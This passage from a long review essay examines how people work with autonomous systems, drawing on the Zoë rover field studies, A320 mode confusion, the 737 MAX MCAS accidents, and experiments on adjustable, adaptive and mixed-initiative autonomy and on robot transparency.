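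Stubbs then tested the full program with 16 robotics students, who had to photograph rocks with two instruments. The eight who used the proxy sent fewer plans, captured more of the rock with one instrument and better predicted what their images would show. Seven of them correctly identified the simulated life on the rocks, compared with five of the eight who worked without the proxy, but this difference was not significant. The analysis seems to treat each participant's three trials as if they came from three different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

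Neither experiment tested the problem with the follow-ups, because the simulated rovers carried out the plans they received and made no scientific decisions of their own that needed explaining. Stubbs also switched off the all-or-nothing groups in the second experiment to keep the task short. The results show that people make fewer mistakes when they can preview what a plan will do. It is still unknown whether a proxy would help them understand a rover that changes the plan along the way.

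### How much of this was due to autonomy

Some of the shift from "what" to "why" was to be expected, because people have few occasions to ask about a rover's reasons when it makes few decisions. The seasons also differed in other ways. In 2004 people had to follow the rover and spray dye on the ground by hand, as Universe Today reported, while in 2005 Zoë could spray the dye itself. The robot report was also new in 2005, and would have reduced the number of context problems even if the rover had stayed the same. Comparing regular operations with science autonomy within 2005 is fairer, since the scientists had the report for both.

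Distance and training may matter as much as autonomy. In an earlier report on two weeks of observations, *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006) attributed the scientists' errors to geographic distance and the different perspectives of the disciplines involved. These factors can cause misunderstandings between people on different continents even without a robot.

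The problem may also have been the rover's competence. The engineer agreed that Zoë should have followed up on the first day, so the software had failed. A clear explanation would not have fixed the software, but it might still have helped, because scientists who knew about the rounding could have chosen distances that avoided it.

Counts of problems also don't show whether the team got more or less science done. *Autonomous Rover Detection and Response Applied to the Search for Life* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2006) comes closest to measuring output. The samples Zoë chose for follow-up were significantly more likely to contain photosynthetic organisms than samples chosen at random, and the scientists kept using the system. The autonomy was therefore probably worth having, even though it confused its users. But nobody compared Zoë's choices with the scientists' own, or with those of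 a team whose rover explained its decisions.

All of this comes from one project, and a strict definition of mixed initiative would exclude it. Zoë could start work of its own, but authority could not pass back and forth between the rover and the scientists during the day, so the scientists could only correct it in the next plan. The study is good evidence about what people need to know when they work with a distant, fairly independent machine, but much weaker evidence that autonomy made the team perform worse.

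### Telling a Mars rover what you want

The proxy depends on scientists being able to state their goals before the rover sets off. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, give reasons to doubt that they can. They interviewed ten people who helped to operate the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance, and found that scientists' intentions formed gradually. Scientists start planning with rough ideas of what they might observe and how much power and time they will have. They learn what they want by comparing possible plans and negotiating with other scientists and engineers.

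Much of this depends on go-betweens who explain the scientists' purposes to the engineers and the engineers' limits to the scientists. The missions did not create some of these roles until months after operations began, when the need was obvious. One interviewee said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication". If colleagues who speak every day find this hard, a scientist will not easily write down all the information a rover needs.

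At present, people on Earth settle most of the trade-offs, and the rover normally departs very little from the plan. A more autonomous rover would have to settle some of them alone, so its operators would have to foresee them. Chan and colleagues criticise researchers who assume that people can express their intent perfectly in advance, and recommend systems that let people develop their intent over several rounds.

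Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, designed tools at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Scientists give the spacecraft a ranked list of more goals than it can meet. Simulations then show the different things it might do, and the team adjusts the goals until the likely outcomes are acceptable. The tools are close to what Stubbs proposed, except that they simulate a spacecraft that makes its own choices.

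Other tools deal with the data the spacecraft sends back. In one scenario, the camera resets, an observation overruns and the spacecraft drops some lower-priority targets. Scientists who saw only the gap in their data would be as puzzled as the Atacama team was by the missing follow-ups. The proposed display therefore links each decision to the scientists' goals, the spacecraft's condition and what it had detected around it. The designers also want operators to be able to spot faults that the spacecraft's decisions might hide, much as the 747's autopilot hid a failing engine.

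In a preliminary study, spacecraft operators and scientists at the laboratory tried mock-ups of these tools, and Castano and colleagues judged the tools suitable for the job. They deferred work on the software that would explain an undesirable prediction and suggest how to change the goals.

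## Airliner cockpits: the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots share the controls with automation that can change its behaviour mid-flight. They may have less than a minute to work out why, whereas Zoë's scientists could spend an evening working out why the rover had skipped a measurement.

An automatic flight system has many modes. The mode determines what the system controls, such as rate of descent or airspeed, and how it responds to the pilots, so turning the same knob can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when pilots believe the system is in one mode but it is in another. This often leads to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something unexpected or fails to do what the pilots expected.

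*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) examined how pilots used the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its planned route. Sarter and Woods gathered pilots' experiences and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of it. Their *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (1997) examined the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority than that of earlier airliners. They collected A320 pilots' reports of automation surprises and asked the pilots how they monitored the automation and what they thought of the aircraft's unusual flight controls.

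Reports like these can show what kinds of surprises happen, but not how often, and they leave out any mode change that nobody noticed. Simulated flights avoid the second problem because researchers can see what the automation did as well as what the pilots remember. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) had A320 pilots fly complete simulated flights, and surprises occurred there too. They argued that poor mode awareness is a symptom of bad coordination between people and machines, and that pilots should not be blamed for it.

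### A mode change that nobody asked for

Some mode changes happen without anyone selecting the new mode. The automation may switch when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, or as a side effect of something a pilot enters for another purpose. An Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, killing 92 people, after what was probably a change of this kind. In Sarter and Woods's account, it went roughly as follows:

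1. During the approach, the aircraft comes within about 200 feet of an altitude the crew entered earlier. The automation switches itself to altitude acquisition mode, in which it starts to level off.
2. A pilot enters a lower altitude. In some modes this would only store a new target. In altitude acquisition, it also switches the automation to open descent.
3. In open descent, the engines go to idle and the automation controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. On an approach, the crew would want engine thrust to control the speed.
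4. A short label on the flight display changes. The pilots have not asked for a new mode, so they have no particular reason to look at it.
5. The aircraft keeps descending, as they expect, but with idling engines it cannot stay on its path and also keep its speed. The pilots realise this about ten seconds before impact, which is too late.

The label was in view the whole time. A more noticeable one might have helped at step 4, but the pilots also needed to know that a new altitude means something different within 200 feet of the old one. Without knowing that rule, they could not predict the change, so they did not know when to check for it.

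A study of automated cockpits, described by the aviation journalist Learmount, found that pilots often poorly understood what the automation does. The study's co-chair, Kathy Abbott of NASA, said that most pilots reported learning to handle it mainly on the job, and that it took them about a year of airline flying to become competent.

The same study cited the 1994 crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya, where a pilot tried to overpower the autopilot. He used the control column to push the nose down while the autopilot used a different part of the tail to push it up. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the conflict was reversed, with the software using the tail to push the nose down while the pilots used it to pull the nose up.

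### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

A pilot can raise or lower an airliner's nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail. Trimming moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that carries the elevators, so the pilot does not have to keep holding the column. Pilots of the 737 trim with switches on the control wheel, and automatic functions can also trim. If the stabiliser moves far enough in one direction, the elevators can no longer make up for it.

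Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this would have made the control column feel lighter near a stall than FAA rules allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trims the nose down so that the column feels heavier. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large.

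The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly gave a high angle, this happened:

1. MCAS trimmed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement took just over nine seconds.
2. A pilot could interrupt it at any time by using the trim switches to bring the nose back up.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
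4. Five seconds later, if the sensor still gave a high angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down again from wherever the stabiliser now was.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully reverse each MCAS movement before releasing the trim switch. But a one-second correction reset MCAS just as a ten-second one did, so if a pilot reversed only part of each movement, the nose-down trim would build up. Stabiliser position is measured in units of one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. Lion Air flight 610 took off at 6.6 units. Two full movements without correction would have left the stabiliser at 1.6, and a third would have taken it to its nose-down limit.

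KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on that flight, describes another change that pilots could not see. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

Neither the flight manual nor pilot training included information about MCAS. Pilots did know the general procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it should not. They were to hold the column firmly, disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand. The wheel also turns by itself whenever the stabiliser moves, so pilots could see MCAS's actions even though they had not been told the system existed.

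Many crews also lacked an alert that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant this alert, AOA DISAGREE, to be standard, but in 2017 it discovered that the software displayed the alert only if an airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, but Lion Air was not among them. Boeing decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

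### Lion Air flight 610

The captain's speed and altitude readings failed repeatedly from 26 October 2018, days before the crash. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, but the installation test did not detect the error.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and ran for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, found that his were wrong, and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the movements resumed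 almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. Engineers cleaned an electrical connector and flushed air out of part of the airspeed system, then released the aircraft. The captain also filed an electronic safety report that mentioned automatic trim "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed with a different crew.

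The stick shaker started again as flight 610 left the ground, and the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The first officer asked air traffic control how high the aircraft was. The stabiliser then moved as follows, according to KNKT's record of the flight:

| Local time | Software | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:22:33 | The flaps are up. Trims nose down for 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units | Captain asks for the flaps again and trims up to 4.7 |
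| 06:25:27 | The flaps are up again. MCAS trims nose down for 2 seconds | Captain trims up for 6 seconds |
| 06:25:40 to 06:30:42 | MCAS activates 20 more times | Crew trims up after every activation, and recorded values stay between 4.5 and 6.3 |
| 06:30:48 | | Captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 06:31:00 | Trims nose down for 8 seconds, to 3.4 | First officer trims up for 1 second |
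| 06:31:15 | MCAS activates for 3 seconds | First officer trims up for 1 second, then 4 more, to 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds, to 1.3 | First officer warns that the aircraft is flying down, and trims up for 2 seconds |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS activates for 4 seconds, to 0.3 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds |
| 06:31:53 | MCAS activates again | The recordings end within two seconds |

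All 189 people on board died.

The crew had unknowingly found a way to disable MCAS, which could not act until the flaps were fully up again, more than two and a half minutes later. During that time, automatic trim still made several short nose-down movements, presumably from an older function that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes, so it was hard to notice that MCAS had stopped. The crew then retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS started again.

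For the next five minutes the captain kept the aircraft roughly level. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which would not have stopped the stabiliser, and then read it aloud while answering air traffic control. KNKT's record contains the captain's request for the first officer to take over, but no warning that the aircraft needed several seconds of nose-up trim about every 15 seconds. The first officer made shorter corrections than the captain had. In the last minute he trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds, while the automatic system trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds. Near the end he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kilograms).

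### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual. The new text described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trimming and growing force on the column. It required crews to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

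Four months later, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees more than the right sensor's. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes what followed, based on preliminary findings. MCAS trimmed nose down for nine seconds, and the captain undid part of the movement. When MCAS activated again, he undid all of the second movement but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them.

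Switching off the trim motor stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim that could have raised the nose. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary findings, the crew reported that trimming by hand was not working, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

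The Ethiopian crew therefore knew enough to identify the right switches but still could not recover. The aircraft would have been much easier to fly if they had used the electric trim earlier and for longer before the cutout. So the order of the steps and the time available, along with the software, help explain the crash.

### Hidden, ambiguous and too powerful

MCAS was hidden from pilots, who had no name for it, no description of its rules and no message when it acted. A pilot who knew the rules could have kept the flaps extended, or expected MCAS to act again five seconds after each correction. But the Denpasar crew saved their aircraft without knowing about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew lost theirs after the FAA had described its effects. Information about MCAS was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, although three flights with different crews and sensor errors cannot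 show how much it would help on average.

The effects of the failure were also ambiguous. One bad sensor set off the stick shaker, the speed and altitude warnings and the nose-down trim, and most of these suggested an airspeed problem. Even the moving trim wheel was ambiguous, because an older automatic trim function also turns it in manual flight. The Denpasar captain noticed the movement but wrongly attributed it to that older function in his safety report.

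Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but it did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots did not experience the stick shaker or conflicting instrument readings. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a runaway stabiliser, and rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four grades. In the accidents, the trimming was intermittent, stopping whenever a pilot used the switches and then starting again.

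The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The crews on all three 737 MAX flights responded differently than Boeing had assumed. The board compared this with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which French investigators found that successive failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes. These findings complicate Norman's argument for more feedback, because the 737 crews already had a great deal of it. They needed a signal that identified the cause or the first action to take.

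The last fault was that the software had too much authority over the stabiliser. MCAS moved it by the same amount each time, regardless of its current position, and nothing limited the total. Repeated movements could therefore put the aircraft beyond what the pilots could correct with the column. This fault best explains why confusion was fatal. If MCAS had been able to act only once on flight 610, it would have left the stabiliser at 3.8 units, which the captain started to correct within seconds. The column would still have shaken and the instruments would still have disagreed, but the crew could probably have controlled the aircraft.

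### Sensors, maintenance, training and certification

Neither accident would have happened in this way with two working sensors. But sensors fail on other airliners too, and the previous generation of 737 had no MCAS to act on a false reading. KNKT's report includes Boeing's list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated. Of these, 21 returned to the airport, five continued and three diverted; the crew's decision on the remaining flight is unknown. Only the flight from Denpasar was on a 737 MAX. The list does not show how many warnings came from bad sensors, so it is only weak evidence that the same failure was easier to handle on older aircraft.

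Maintenance played a large part in the Lion Air crash. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and a properly performed installation test should have caught the error. The engineer did not record the test results, and some of the photographs he gave investigators as evidence of the work showed a different aircraft. The missing sensor alert may have mattered more on the ground than in the air, because its checklist gave pilots nothing to do. KNKT found that the maintenance steps linked to that alert were the only ones that would have fixed the reported problem.

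Training had weaknesses too. The first officer's instructors had noted problems with situation awareness, manual flying and finding the right checklist, and the captain's record included advice to improve teamwork in emergencies. These remarks fit the accident, but investigators selected them afterwards from years of training records, and both pilots had passed their most recent checks. *Lion Air Flight 610* by Molloy (2019) summarises KNKT's nine contributing factors and describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have occurred without the other factors.

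Investigators disagree more openly about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. After the Ethiopian investigators left the NTSB's comments out of the report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The NTSB argued that the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB (2023) repeated this complaint and disputed several other findings. The NTSB's earlier report on pilot assumptions does not settle the matter, because its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said at its release that it did not analyse the pilots' actions in the two accidents.

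These faults reached airline service through the certification process. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in a report written by its majority staff, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures and a "culture of concealment" among the report's main factors.

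The FAA had also reasoned, generously, that because the Denpasar crew had used the cutout switches, an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures. But this was a single success, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and the next crew to face the same failure had died.

### What Boeing changed

The 737 MAX did not return to service until the FAA had approved a long list of changes. Some gave pilots more information, while others reduced what MCAS could do or made it less likely to act on bad data:

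| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Fewer mistaken activations |
| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high | Less power |
| MCAS must leave enough elevator movement for pilots to control the aircraft with the column | Less power |
| The flight computers check each other's trim commands and shut down faulty ones | Less power |
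| The sensor disagreement alert works on every aircraft | More information |
| A further alert appears when the software disables MCAS because of a sensor failure | More information |
| Pilots receive training on MCAS and eight new or revised procedures | More information |

The sensor comparison alone would have stopped MCAS on both accident flights, where the readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. The crews would still have faced false warnings, but MCAS would not have moved the stabiliser. The FAA's stated aim was that safety should not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, so it did not rely solely on giving pilots better information.

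Boeing made the changes together, so later safe flights cannot show how much each one contributed. The FAA's review also excluded airlines' maintenance practices and the effectiveness of their pilot training. The NTSB had asked more broadly in 2019 for design standards for tools that help pilots find the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. It wanted these tools on other airliners as well, because in closely connected systems one failed part can set off an alert in every system that uses its data.

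## Search robots and shared workspaces: who may change the agent's autonomy

On the 737 MAX, the software decided when to start moving the stabiliser, and the pilots could only react. Researchers have compared other ways of dividing such decisions between operators and search robots. These robots can switch between several levels of autonomy during a job, so someone has to decide when to switch.

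In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) call an arrangement adjustable autonomy if only the operator can change the agent's level of autonomy, adaptive autonomy if only the agent can, and mixed initiative if either can. This use of "mixed initiative" is narrower than the usual one.

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged office building for survivors. It can drive itself to a point the operator picks on a map, or she can steer it with a joystick. While the robot is driving itself, it reaches a doorway half-blocked by a fallen box and slows to a crawl.

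- Under adjustable autonomy, the robot keeps trying the gap until the operator notices and takes the joystick. If she is busy writing down where she saw a survivor, it may be stuck for a while.
- Under adaptive autonomy, the robot detects that it has stopped making progress and gives her control, whether or not she is ready. If it then judges that she is driving too slowly, it takes control back, and she cannot refuse.
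- Under mixed initiative, she can take over as soon as she sees the box, and the robot can hand over if she hasn't seen it. But it may also take control back while she is edging through the doorway. She can overrule it, and it can overrule her again.

### Two hundred robots and five missing people

Hardin and Goodrich compared the arrangements in a simulated wilderness search. Each participant supervised 200 robots searching for five missing people. Ten belongings lay around each person, and the map also held many irrelevant items. The robots added whatever they found to a queue, and the participant marked each item as relevant or not. Each participant did four ten-minute trials.

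The robots had three levels of autonomy. At the high level, they chose their own areas and swept them in lines 30 metres apart. At the medium level, a group searched around one belonging, 6 metres apart, until the participant confirmed that the group had found its owner. At the low level, they swept an area the participant assigned and then waited.

Under adaptive autonomy, participants could only classify items, although each belonging they confirmed triggered a close search. Under adjustable autonomy, they assigned the robots and changed their autonomy levels themselves. Under mixed initiative, participants could send robots anywhere, but the robots also started close searches and chose a new area whenever they had no tasks left.

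The first experiment had 12 participants and varied the workload by placing either 200 or 400 irrelevant items on the map. The extra items slowed classification, but neither the workload nor the arrangement significantly affected how many people the teams found.

The second experiment had 18 participants, some of whom got a map of likely areas, one of them wrong. Hardin and Goodrich also slowed the robots down and halved their chance of detecting anything they passed, which made human guidance more valuable. This time the arrangements did differ:

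| | Adaptive | Adjustable | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most (tied) | Most (tied) |
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Simulator steps to classify an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |
| Time robots sat idle | None | 18% | None |

Probability of success combines how likely a missing person was to be in an area with how likely the robots were to detect them there. Mixed initiative did best on this measure and took less management effort than adjustable autonomy. The differences across the three arrangements were significant, but Hardin and Goodrich don't report a separate test of mixed initiative against adjustable autonomy on this measure. The clearest result is that adaptive autonomy did worst, but only after the researchers had made the robots worse at searching alone.

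Participants' inability to direct the robots explains that result better than opacity does. The adaptive robots covered the most ground and found the most items, but most items on the map were irrelevant, and participants could not send the robots somewhere more promising. In coactive design terms, the robots lacked directability.

### Robots that don't wait, and a display that keeps up

Hardin and Goodrich write that mixed initiative seems to require two things to work with large teams of robots. The robots must be able to make progress in most circumstances without waiting for a person, and the display must help the person quickly understand and change the progress and intent of several robots. In their conclusion, they add that people and robots should be good at different things. In their simulation, people were better at picking likely areas, and robots were better at covering ground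 systematically. People were rather bad at logistics and often sent robots across the map when others were closer.

The idle time supports the first requirement. If a robot stops whenever it finishes a task, the operator has to keep assigning it new work, and no operator can do that for 200 robots while also classifying items.

The evidence for the second requirement is indirect, because the experiments did not compare displays. It comes from the causes of the robots' idle time. Some participants were too busy to respond, but others did not notice that robots had finished, or had trouble finding the idle ones on the screen. The display therefore partly hid the robots' state, and this did the most damage under adjustable autonomy, where robots had the least freedom. More autonomy made these teams less vulnerable to a poor display, because under mixed initiative a robot that finished unnoticed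 would choose another area by itself.

### An office agent that adapts its autonomy

Fifteen years later, *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested an agent that changed its own level of autonomy while working with a single partner. In a simulated office, a person and a robot unpacked deliveries, shelved books, filed documents and threw away rubbish. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch the labels for them, so neither could do the whole job alone. If nobody answered the doorbell in time, the team missed a delivery.

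Each of the 50 participants worked with one of five versions of the agent for three eight-minute trials. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy. The fifth switched between levels using rules based on five factors: how confident the agent was, how serious a failure would be, what the person seemed to be doing and could see, which of them was better at the task, and whether the change would disrupt the person's own work. For example, it fetched a label if it was confident about the colour, and otherwise asked.

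| Version | What the agent does if the doorbell rings while it is busy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries on with its task | 206 |
| Low | Asks what to do | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggests answering and waits for approval | 203 |
| High | Answers and tells the person | 211 |
| Adaptive | Answers, or asks the person to do it | 220 |

The adaptive agent's teams had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were significant, although the researchers conclude that team performance was best with this agent. With ten people per version, the study had little chance of detecting differences this small. If each person contributed one score and the spread stayed the same, reliably detecting the gap between 211 and 220 would take about 250 people per group. Teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents did accept significantly more deliveries than the others.

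Participants rated the adaptive agent the most intelligent on average, at 3.6 out of 5, but only its difference from the agent with no autonomy (2.1) was significant. It scored 3.9 for capability, below the moderate agent's 4.5, but this difference was not significant.

Participants got messages in which the agent asked about an action, suggested one or announced one, but the study describes no indicator of the current autonomy level and no explanation when it changed. Participants therefore had to work out for themselves why the agent fetched one label unasked and then asked about the next. They responded to only 27% of the low-autonomy agent's questions, and some said they had been too focused on their own work to notice them.

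The high-autonomy agent sometimes brought a label of the wrong colour. This annoyed people but did little harm to the team's performance, because they could see the label and usually either prepared a matching document or sent the agent for another label. The participants also disliked suggestions that they change what they were doing. One was already on the way to the shelf by the door when the agent asked them to answer the doorbell. The agent had misjudged the person's plan, and explaining its own reasoning better would not have made the request more useful.

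### Conflict for control

When the operator and the agent can both change the autonomy level, they can keep reversing each other's choice, which researchers call conflict for control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports this conflict with a robot much like the one in the doorway. The robot had two levels, joystick control and self-driving, and a program called a control switcher could switch it between them.

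The switcher compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose. The planner has a map of the building but does not know about unexpected obstacles. If *e* is the latest gap between the two speeds, the switcher updates a running error *E* like this:

*E*(new) = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × *E*(old)

The error therefore grows little during a short pause but a lot during a long one. A large error is taken as a sign that whoever is driving is doing badly, so the switcher gives control to the other side. The exception is when the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.

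In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena. They took 374 seconds on average under mixed initiative, 392 when only the switcher could change the autonomy level, and 419 when only the operator could. But they had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of the 45-second difference between those runs and mixed initiative. The switcher also seems to have done too little to account for that difference, since it made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run and none for four participants.

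The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. They took 328 seconds when only they could change the autonomy level, 350 under mixed initiative and 366 with the joystick alone. The difference between the first two times was not significant, so the advantage seen in the simulation did not reappear. Switches rose from about 9 per run when only the operators could make them to 15 under mixed initiative. The switcher made 3.4 of the 15, so the operators made nearly 12, more than they made on their own.

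Chiou and colleagues think many of the extra switches came from conflict. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to get past a box that narrowed an office doorway. The switcher detected only that the robot was not heading for its goal at the expected speed, so it turned on self-driving. The operators had not finished, so they took control back. Runs in which the switcher intervened more often also took longer. Conflict may have slowed people down, or the switcher may have intervened more when people were already slow.

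Operators could hardly have missed these interventions, because each one came with an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, a spoken announcement of the new level and a notice on the screen. They knew that control had shifted but not why, and the switcher had no information about why they kept taking it back. Similarly, if Ben turns the heating down because he has a fever, Ana may notice only that the flat is cold and turn it up again. Both can see the thermostat, but they will keep changing it until Ben mentions his fever.

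The operator and the robot therefore both need to know when authority changes and why. If the robot hands over control while the operator is looking at her notes, nobody is driving. They need the reason to decide whether to accept the change. An operator who learns that the robot took over because it had stood still for too long can let it drive on, or tell it that she stopped on purpose. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), experts stressed that teammates should be able to anticipate changes of authority, but the taxonomy gives less detail about what a robot should know about its human partner than about what the human should know about the robot.

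In a later experiment, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, 2022) gave the same switcher two sources of information about the operator. It used a webcam to estimate from the operator's head position whether they were looking at the controls, and another program to infer where they were trying to go. The switcher did not hand control to someone who was looking away, and it left operators alone if they seemed to be exploring.

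Thirteen people drove a simulated robot with both switchers. Conflicts fell from 9.9 per run to 4.8 by the experimenters' count, and participants reported a similar drop. Collisions fell from 1.2 per run to 0.2. Completion time and workload did not change significantly. The researchers had improved the robot's understanding of the operators without giving operators a better explanation of its behaviour, so the original problem was at least partly that the robot could not recognise what the person was doing.

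A switcher could also account for how readily a particular operator intervenes. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models this mathematically. In a simplified version with single numbers, a person takes over from the machine only when the expected benefit of human control reaches *H*/*p*, where *p* is the person's tendency to override and *H* is a penalty the designer sets. If *H* is 2, an alert operator with a *p* of 0.8 steps in when the benefit reaches 2.5, while a tired or trusting one with a *p* of 0.2 waits until it reaches 10.

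*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using rules from this research to help software agents decide whether to act, ask for information, seek authorisation or hand back control. It adds that users should be able to limit what an agent may do, and that the agent should respect those limits even if it could earn more autonomy. The robot experiments mostly left out this restriction.

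### Changing only what the operator can see

These results count against the unqualified claim that autonomy hurts team performance. In the wilderness search, the mixed-initiative robots, which could find their own work and also take direction, found about as many people as the robots that had to wait for orders, and took less effort to manage. The adaptive robots, which found their own work but could not be directed, did worst. In the office, teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents accepted more deliveries than the rest. Autonomy seems to cause trouble when the operator cannot redirect the agent, or when the agent acts against a plan it doesn't understand. The results favour agents whose autonomy varies and whose behaviour people can follow. But none of these experiments changed only what the operator could see, so they cannot show that transparency made the difference.

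Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, did run that comparison, with a robot arm that blends its own movements with the user's joystick commands. The robot guesses which object the user wants and takes a larger share of control as its confidence grows. The 25 participants used it to shelve groceries and sort recycling. In one version the robot did not reveal its guess. In the others it showed the guess on a screen or spoke it aloud, with or without its confidence in the alternatives.

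With all four kinds of feedback, the goal the robot inferred matched the user's actual goal significantly more of the time and changed less often. Since the controller was identical throughout, the improvement must have come from how people used the joystick once they knew which goal the robot had inferred. Adding the confidence figures brought no measurable further benefit. Trust rose significantly only when the screen showed just the robot's most likely goal during the more cluttered recycling task. These results are good evidence that transparency improves coordination but weaker evidence about performance, because Belsare and colleagues measured agreement between user and robot, not how quickly or accurately they finished the job.

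A robot can also reveal its guess through the way it moves. When two objects are close together, the shortest paths to them look much alike. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot exaggerate its path so that it pointed clearly at one of them. In a simulation with 20 people, participants recognised halfway through a movement that the robot had guessed correctly in 38% of trials with the ordinary path and in 96% to 99% with the clearer ones. With a real arm and 15 people, the clearer path reduced joystick effort by 27% but made the movement take 12% longer. Some of the saved effort may have come from the change in path itself rather than from better communication.

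Some participants in the simulation found the most exaggerated movements too assertive. Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Their system reduces the user's share of control from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot's confidence grows and it nears the object, so a user who spotted the mistake would have little control left to correct it.

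## Army experiments: showing operators what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Since about 2015, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have run experiments like Belsare and colleagues' robot-arm study, mostly with agents that propose routes or plans for military vehicles. They divided transparency into several kinds of information and added them one at a time to find out which improve an operator's decisions.

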